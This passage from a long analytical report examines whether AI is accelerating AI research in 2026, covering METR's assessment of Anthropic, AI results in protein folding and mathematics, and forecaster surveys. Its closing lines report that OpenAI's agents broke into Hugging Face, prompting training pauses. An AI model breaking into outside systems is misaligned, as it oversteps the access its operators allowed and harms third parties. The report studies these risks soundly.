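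Several people think the reaction has been too strong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version of METR's report, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam points to data on real work inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario projects.

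AI's contribution to research was thus the scenario's weakest indicator in February and, on a related measure, its strongest in November. Part of the change is real, since AI improved a great deal in between. But the swing from far behind to five months ahead in one year also reflects that nobody measures this contribution well, and the scenario's dates depend heavily on it.

These gradings cover only the scenario's run-up to the takeoff, when people still direct the research and multipliers stay near 2. The claim that AI could compress decades of progress into months depends on multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000, and on AI that can choose experiments better than the best researchers. The scenario could be right about revenue, coding and even the arrival of the superhuman coder, and still be wrong about what follows.

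### What other forecasters expect

Most surveyed forecasters expect slower change than the AI Futures Project does, though they answered different questions. In METR's August 2025 survey, both experts and superforecasters thought it unlikely that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of AI progress to software. If AI made that half five times faster and the other half continued at the same speed, overall progress would be three times as fast. A tripling by 2029 would therefore mean, in effect, that the first milestone's speed-up had arrived by then, two years later than in the scenario.

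*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of the institute's expert panel from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also warned that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. These dates are for arrival only and are compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff afterwards.

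Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The 25 included seven current and four former researchers at leading AI companies and nine academics. The interviews were qualitative, so they produced no median date or speed to compare with the scenario.

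Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Yet 16 voiced technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven brought up limits on compute, and five brought up data. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would require new breakthroughs. Company staff see unpublished systems, but they also work for firms that profit from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those firms.

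One in seven of those invited accepted, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The interviewees' reasons are more informative. Fifteen of them distinguished having or judging research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. This is the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, and in the scenario AI closes it in five months.

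## Protein structures and mathematics: two fields where AI output jumped

AI has already caused a sudden jump in results in two fields. By 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins, and in 2026 AI systems began solving hundreds of open mathematical problems. In each field, the jump affected one step of the work much more than the others.

### Two hundred million proteins

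A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists deposited about 190,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between its opening in 1971 and mid-2022. AlphaFold predicts a shape from the amino acid sequence, often within minutes. Its public database opened in July 2021 with about 350,000 predictions and had more than 200 million a year later.

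Experimenters were adding about 14,000 structures a year, so at that pace they would have needed 14,000 years to produce as many. Biology advanced far less than that. The European institute that hosts the database rated about 35% of the predictions as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many purposes. Many of the proteins come from microbes that nobody had planned to study. Each prediction also shows a single protein in one shape, while many experimental structures show a protein changing shape or bound to a drug molecule. AlphaFold could not have existed without the archive, because its developers trained it on those fifty years of experiments.

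Researchers kept solving structures experimentally at nearly the same pace, with about 14,000 new ones in 2020 and 15,000 in 2024. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in 2024 and found that even very confident ones were sometimes wrong, in overall shape and in detail. They recommend treating predictions as hypotheses that speed up experiments. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, estimated in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold increased their submissions of new experimental structures by more than 40%. It also found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite AlphaFold-related research as other structural biology. Laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may have been more productive anyway, so AlphaFold's true effect could be smaller.

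AlphaFold has helped with an early step in drug development. Lyu and colleagues (2024) searched for molecules that bind to two receptors and succeeded about as often with predicted structures as with experimental ones. But researchers still have to find out which protein to target and whether a drug against it helps patients. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that designs drugs with AlphaFold's successors, hoped to start its first clinical trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026.

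### From contests to open problems

Mathematics has no clinical trials, so the forecast should be much more likely to come true there. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Scientific American, three former medallists graded its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher.

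Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Epoch AI had by then dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Answers to open problems are harder to score because there is no known solution to check them against. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, it had instead found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main list of Erdős problems, had missed. "Open" on Bloom's list meant only that he did not know of a solution.

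Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind did a more careful test in early 2026. They ran a version of Gemini on 700 Erdős problems that the list marked as open, and it produced 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that experts could grade, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Five of those seemed to be new, which is 0.7% of the 700 problems.

By August, OpenAI was announcing harder results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed its disproof in May of a famous Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the tokens would cost roughly $2,000. This seems to be the total for all ten solutions in the sentence Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, but Willison (2026), in a post also called *Ten advances in mathematics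 and theoretical computer science*, reads it as the cost of each. He also notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had spent money on without success.

The October release gives a better idea of the price. OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model tried, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the price per result would be about $1,100 to $11,000. The upper figure is about a month's salary for a senior academic. The rise from 0.7% to 9% is a loose comparison because the 4,000 problems were not the same as Feng's 700.

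### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found such a breakdown in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.

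OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went. On 1 September, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof.

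The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. At the 10 tokens a second assumed earlier for human thought, that is about 1,800 working years of thinking in under four days. This is the clearest example so far of many AI agents solving a single hard problem quickly. We can't estimate λ from it, though, because nobody ran the same problem with fewer agents.

Human mathematicians might have needed only a few more years, or less, to solve the problem, so the agents did not save ninety years. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, said everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. Willison's post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked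 on it with the help of AI for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They had solved a related problem and accused OpenAI of using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to train its models.

A similar doubt applies to one of the August results, a result about infinite groups. Scientific American reports that two recent papers had laid the groundwork for it and that OpenAI's press release did not mention them.

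### Checking the proofs

OpenAI's agents also wrote the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. This took 17 hours. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) considers this the neglected part of the story, because formal proofs were extremely tedious to write until very recently. In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week. At that rate, the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken more than three years.

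A Lean check confirms that a formal statement follows from the rules of logic. People still have to check that the statement matches the original problem and that the readable paper contains the same argument as the Lean proof. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof of Navier–Stokes does not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its agents may have found two different proofs.

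On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on the 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. It had used Lean to formalise the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

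The other 419 need human readers. One expert spending two weeks on each would take about 17 working years to check them all. A hundred experts could finish in a little over two months, if that many were willing. The model had been in training for less than six weeks when OpenAI published the manuscripts.

Few experts have given detailed verdicts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven relevant, only one of them verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to have errors, possibly serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University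 called some of the texts AI slop.

More claims followed before anyone had worked through these. The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Claim | What people or computers have checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Lean accepted a proof; mathematicians interviewed in September believed the result | The paper and the Lean proof differ |
| 372 problems (6 October) | Lean accepted proofs for 300 manuscripts | Most of the rest, and whether the formal statements match the original problems |
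| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October) | OpenAI has published the AI's output for experts to study | Whether the experts accept it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem (26 October) | A committee of five physicists has the 1,147-page proof | Everything, for anyone outside the committee |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | One news report mentions verification | Who verified it, and how |

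Alpöge announced the last of these, a proof he obtained with Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that researchers verified it within days but doesn't name them. AiF's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ*, which relays the same Financial Times report, doesn't mention any verification. Official acceptance takes much longer. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the Clay Institute considers a prize only after a proof has appeared in an approved outlet, undergone at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance among mathematicians.

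### Has discovery sped up?

Announcements show what AI can do, but not whether a whole field is moving faster. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), by two METR researchers, looks for changes in the pace of public discoveries. Its data end in early August, before the Navier–Stokes claim.

| Series | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
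| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers posted online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Solutions from Ben Green's list of 100 problems | Just under 2 a year | 3 by August, one of them partial |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No clear change |

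The number of reported security flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%. That gap could narrow, because attackers may take months or years to use a flaw.

In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found a likely acceleration that is hard to measure. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, too few to establish a trend. The number of solutions to Erdős problems also rose, but their dates are unreliable. Paper counts are also a poor measure, since a paper can contain very little. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers posted online did not contain more results than before 2022, and that errors in theorems had not become rarer. His data predate the large releases of August and October.

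Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithms. They tracked seven series: training speed for two small AI models, file compression, two measures of progress in optimisation, the chess engine Stockfish, and the theoretical cost of multiplying large matrices. AI contributed to both training-speed records, but its gains were not unusually large.

This is the most relevant finding for a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and Rush call it a puzzle. They expected faster progress after Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January 2026 that they had improved the best results on five optimisation problems with a simple model and very little computing. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent far more money on finding flaws, that AI may be worse at optimisation, or that companies may keep their best algorithms secret. AI agents did all the data collection and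 analysis. Cunningham and Rush checked the results as best they could, but warn that mistakes probably remain.

### Does mathematics predict AI research?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the skill AI used to solve hundreds of conjectures to matter more in AI research than in mathematics. He argues that AI is now extremely good at problems with a clear goal and a way to check the answer. Mathematicians want solutions mainly for the understanding they bring. AI companies care much less about theory, and a change that makes training cheaper is valuable to them even if nobody can explain it. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

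Toby Ord had already made the contrary case in August in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, which argues that proof is only one part of mathematics and that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. One line of a journal can hold more possible statements than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still need a way to choose which ones to try. Ord adds that a yes/no question already contains all the information in the resulting theorem except one bit, the answer.

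He also thinks that research within a field soon runs into diminishing returns, until someone opens a new field. Probability theory, for example, let people ask questions that earlier mathematicians could not state. If AI could only prove theorems, β would stay high within each field, and a burst of proofs would fade.

Patel quotes Ord's point and replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask deep questions. This is a good argument that proof alone is valuable, but Ord had not denied that. There is also a hint that AI may be starting to choose questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the October problems and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

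The evidence on algorithms is a harder problem for Patel. Training a small model faster is the kind of well-scoped task he describes, yet the public records show no surge. Secrecy could explain this, and companies do report internal gains. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one key calculation 23% faster, but this shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, because most of the training time went to other work. A mathematical idea also costs little to test once AI can write the proof in Lean, while a new training method may need an expensive experiment. AI's results have so far been weaker in open-ended machine-learning research, where someone must decide what to test.

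### From proof to understanding

By a rough calculation, OpenAI's model may have done about ten years' worth of mathematical problem-solving within weeks. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AI systems, among its apparent October solutions, or 18% of the list. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 101 entries on Green's list between 2019 and 2025, or 1.8% a year, and the estimate assumes that the top 500 would normally be solved at the same rate. If only 42% of the solutions hold up, the figure is about four years. The two lists may differ in difficulty, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but no other field has come as close to fulfilling the forecast.

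The jump in mathematical output was only in solving problems that people had already stated. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper needs serious rewriting and "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. Computers can do more and more of the logical checking, which leaves human understanding as the slowest step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for the October results. He expects some to follow once mathematicians have absorbed the new ideas, unless people leave that task to AI as well.

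Mathematicians may be able to use some results before anyone understands them. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, had already removed technical difficulties from his work. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof, and nobody had finished checking it. If it turns out to be wrong, he may have to redo the work he has built on it.

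## Inside the AI companies in 2026: the measured speed-up

A software intelligence explosion would start inside a handful of companies, and outsiders rarely see their records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks. The study produced the estimate that the pace had doubled, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. The study is the most direct measurement of the feedback loop so far, but outsiders can check very little of it.

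### Eleven weeks of access

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

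Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. The data included:

- test scores for released and unreleased models
- records of how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become
- the compute used for training, and spending on running AI agents
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed which advances
- staff surveys and counts of the code they produced

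METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, though these excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data altogether.

The main result uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before. METR published several ranges for this estimate, so news reports give different ones.

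| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same comparison with other ways of analysing the tests | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same comparison with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

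The last row compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It is a judgement about "well-specified tasks" that most but not all of the METR staff on the project shared.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi notes that the released models alone are also consistent with capability jumping once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise rising at its old rate. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report,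 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

The drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would account for part of the apparent acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is the misleading figure.

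METR lists other possible errors in both directions. Its estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

The forecast depends heavily on which tasks the index includes. In their news report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani mention METR's caveat that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Cunningham and colleagues warned about this kind of narrow acceleration.

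### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With a pace of 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and other causes 0.18. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one, so the progress multiplier is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. Lifland and colleagues derived a similar figure, 1.7, from the same report.

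Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. That would have been the most obvious alternative explanation, since companies have long improved their models mainly by training them on more chips. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

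METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, it changed its view of these limits several times as more data came in, and it is not confident in its conclusion. The finding also doesn't show that progress could run dozens of times faster, which is a much stronger claim.

METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

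### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could disclose only that this had happened and, in general terms, what was missing. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even those who saw the evidence were unsure how to fit it together.

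Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy.

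Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial reason to make its progress look fast. But METR, which reviewed both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

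The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed slightly on an important point, whether AI had doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

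A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic has crossed the threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

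### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than the doubled pace suggests. In March 2026, the company asked 130 of them how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer was 4 times as much. By October, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

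METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave the October figures with little effort, in informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey, criticising its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that the tools made them faster. Those early-2025 tools are now obsolete, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

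In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic developer produced about eight times as much code as before coding agents. But Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. In every standard economic model he tried, output per researcher more than doubled (Kwa 2026). The gain is well below 8 times because coding is only part of research. For example, if coding accounts for a third of research and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, then eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That assumption would have failed in late 2025, when Anthropic judged Claude's code to be somewhat worse than its employees'. Some of Kwa's colleagues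 at METR disagree with his conclusion.

It is also unclear what employees mean by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition, under which AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be just as happy to have no AI but have every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. By that standard, the author considered a fourfold gain very unlikely.

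Cotra, however, argues that a doubled pace requires a gain even larger than that. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each contributes half and compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contribute two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
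2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she arrives at about 10 times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the employees' 12. But the third step is very sensitive to the numbers put into it. Suppose, as in Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate, that research inputs had to triple every year to sustain the old pace, with λ and β both equal to 1. Labour then has to be 12 times as productive after six months of algorithmic progress at twice the old pace, and 81 times as productive after six months at three times the old pace. The agreement between Cotra's figure and the employees' answers therefore only weakly supports either.

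If the employees are roughly right, their answers count against the strong forecast. Researchers working ten times faster would have only doubled the pace of progress, much as one would expect if experiments and training limit how fast progress can go.

### Who does the research

Most of the speed-up seems to come from AI assisting people. Staff told METR that AI's autonomous contributions mattered less, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary of the findings, AI alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

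Anthropic's own measure of automation is rising much faster. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece Claude had led. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolates from the data and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

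Two observations allow very different extrapolations. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, the same two points imply about 92% by February 2027. Either path could also flatten out if the remaining work is the hardest to automate. The share of tasks also doesn't measure the speed-up, because Claude could lead a quarter of all projects and still contribute little to the few that matter most.

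OpenAI uses a different milestone. On 6 September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and choose what to study. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The need for human guidance could still limit how many copies a company can use. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

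An outside test shows what the remaining gap may look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A second run on one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

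This result fits the distinction many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues drew between carrying out research and judging it. But two case studies can't establish how often agents fail, and the people who judged the papers had answered the same questions themselves. The models were also older than the ones Anthropic was using by October. Still, neither company's figures contradict the result, because Claude's lead and OpenAI's intern both leave people in charge of judging the work.

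### No doubling in public

The best public models have not improved as quickly as we would expect if AI research were moving twice as fast everywhere. On Epoch AI's public index, the top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year. Progress sped up in 2024 but has been steady since.

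In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam used evidence like this to argue that the predicted acceleration had not appeared. In his reading, OpenAI's results on real research tasks stayed flat even as its staff got access to better models.

One company can double its pace without changing how fast the best public score rises. In an invented example, the best score rises by 15 points a year, while Anthropic's models start 9 points behind and improve by 10 points a year. If Anthropic then sped up to 19 points a year, it would need more than two years to catch up, and the best score would not be affected until then. The slow start that METR lists among its doubts would have this effect. The public index also leaves out models that companies use only internally, and the newest of these contributed to METR's result.

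Both explanations could be partly true. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its acceleration should end once it leads. If the difference comes from unreleased models, the public index should start to rise faster when the companies release them. The 1.4 that METR obtained from all companies' models lies between the two cases. It would be a large change for a single year, but it is closer to the public trend than to a takeoff.

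### A doubled pace without a self-sustaining loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI was not yet improving itself enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. METR's finding is compatible with this, because even a one-off jump in research effort raises the pace for a while.

Suppose AI doubles research effort in a single day, with no further gains from AI after that, while staff and compute keep tripling every year and λ and β both equal 1. Progress in algorithms first runs at twice its old pace, then slows to 1.4 times that pace after six months and 1.2 times after a year. The average over the year is about 1.5 times the old pace.

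Anthropic's pace did not fade like this, so AI's contribution must have grown during the year, unless something else made up the difference. Better models could explain that growth, but so could more spending on running them. Only growth from better models would be feedback in the strict sense. Spending on chips comes from customers and investors, and METR did not test what would happen if that spending stopped growing.

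The employees' estimates can be roughly compared with the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate, each point of model improvement must make staff 15% more productive to reach it. The employees' reported gain rose from 4 times in March to 12 times in October. If Anthropic's models improved only as fast as Epoch AI's public trend, they gained about 8 points in those seven months, and each point made staff about 14% more productive. At twice that rate, they gained about 16 points, or about 7% per point. Both figures fall short of 15%, even though the employees' answers, which METR considers very weak, probably exaggerate the gain. With the highest estimate of how fast algorithms improve, however, the threshold is only 7%, and both figures would reach it.

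The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but only by a small margin, so better measurements could change this conclusion. A company could test it directly by holding staff and chips constant for several months and checking whether progress still sped up, but none is likely to do so while competing with the others.

### From twofold to sixtyfold

Making thirty years of progress in six months requires a sixtyfold pace, which is almost five doublings up from a pace of 2. One measured doubling is compatible with all three paths in the table, so we can't infer from it how long the next five would take.

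| What happens after October 2026 | Pace reaches 60 times the old one | Thirty years' worth of progress takes |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays at 2 | Never | 15 years |
| The pace doubles every year | After 4.9 years | 3.5 years |
| The pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress | After about 17 months | About 17 months |

The assumption in the last row is based on Anthropic making roughly two years' worth of progress while its pace doubled. That path is hyperbolic, with only about ten years' worth of progress in the first 16 or 17 months and then, on paper, everything else within about two and a half weeks. Cotra similarly warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She offers this to indicate the risk, and a single year of data cannot show that the pace follows such a curve.

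By her own formula, making AI progress sixty times as fast would require algorithms to improve 119 times as fast, if algorithms and training compute each contribute half of progress and compute keeps growing as before. If labour and experiments matter equally to improving algorithms, that would take about 14,000 times as much research labour, even if ideas get no harder to find. Adding 10 million AI researchers to 5,000 human ones, as estimated earlier, would multiply research labour by about 2,000. AI progress would then be about 23 times as fast at first, which is enormous but well short of 60.

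The Epoch Capabilities Index is also hard to extrapolate over decades. At 14 points a year, thirty years of progress would be a gain of 420 points, while GPT-6 Astra scores about 41 points higher than GPT-4. Nobody knows whether a 420-point gain is possible or would mean anything. METR also measured progress only in AI, not in fields such as medicine.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

The forecast also assumes that nobody slows the process down. In 2026, companies slowed it down several times, usually after their own agents had caused trouble.

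- In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.
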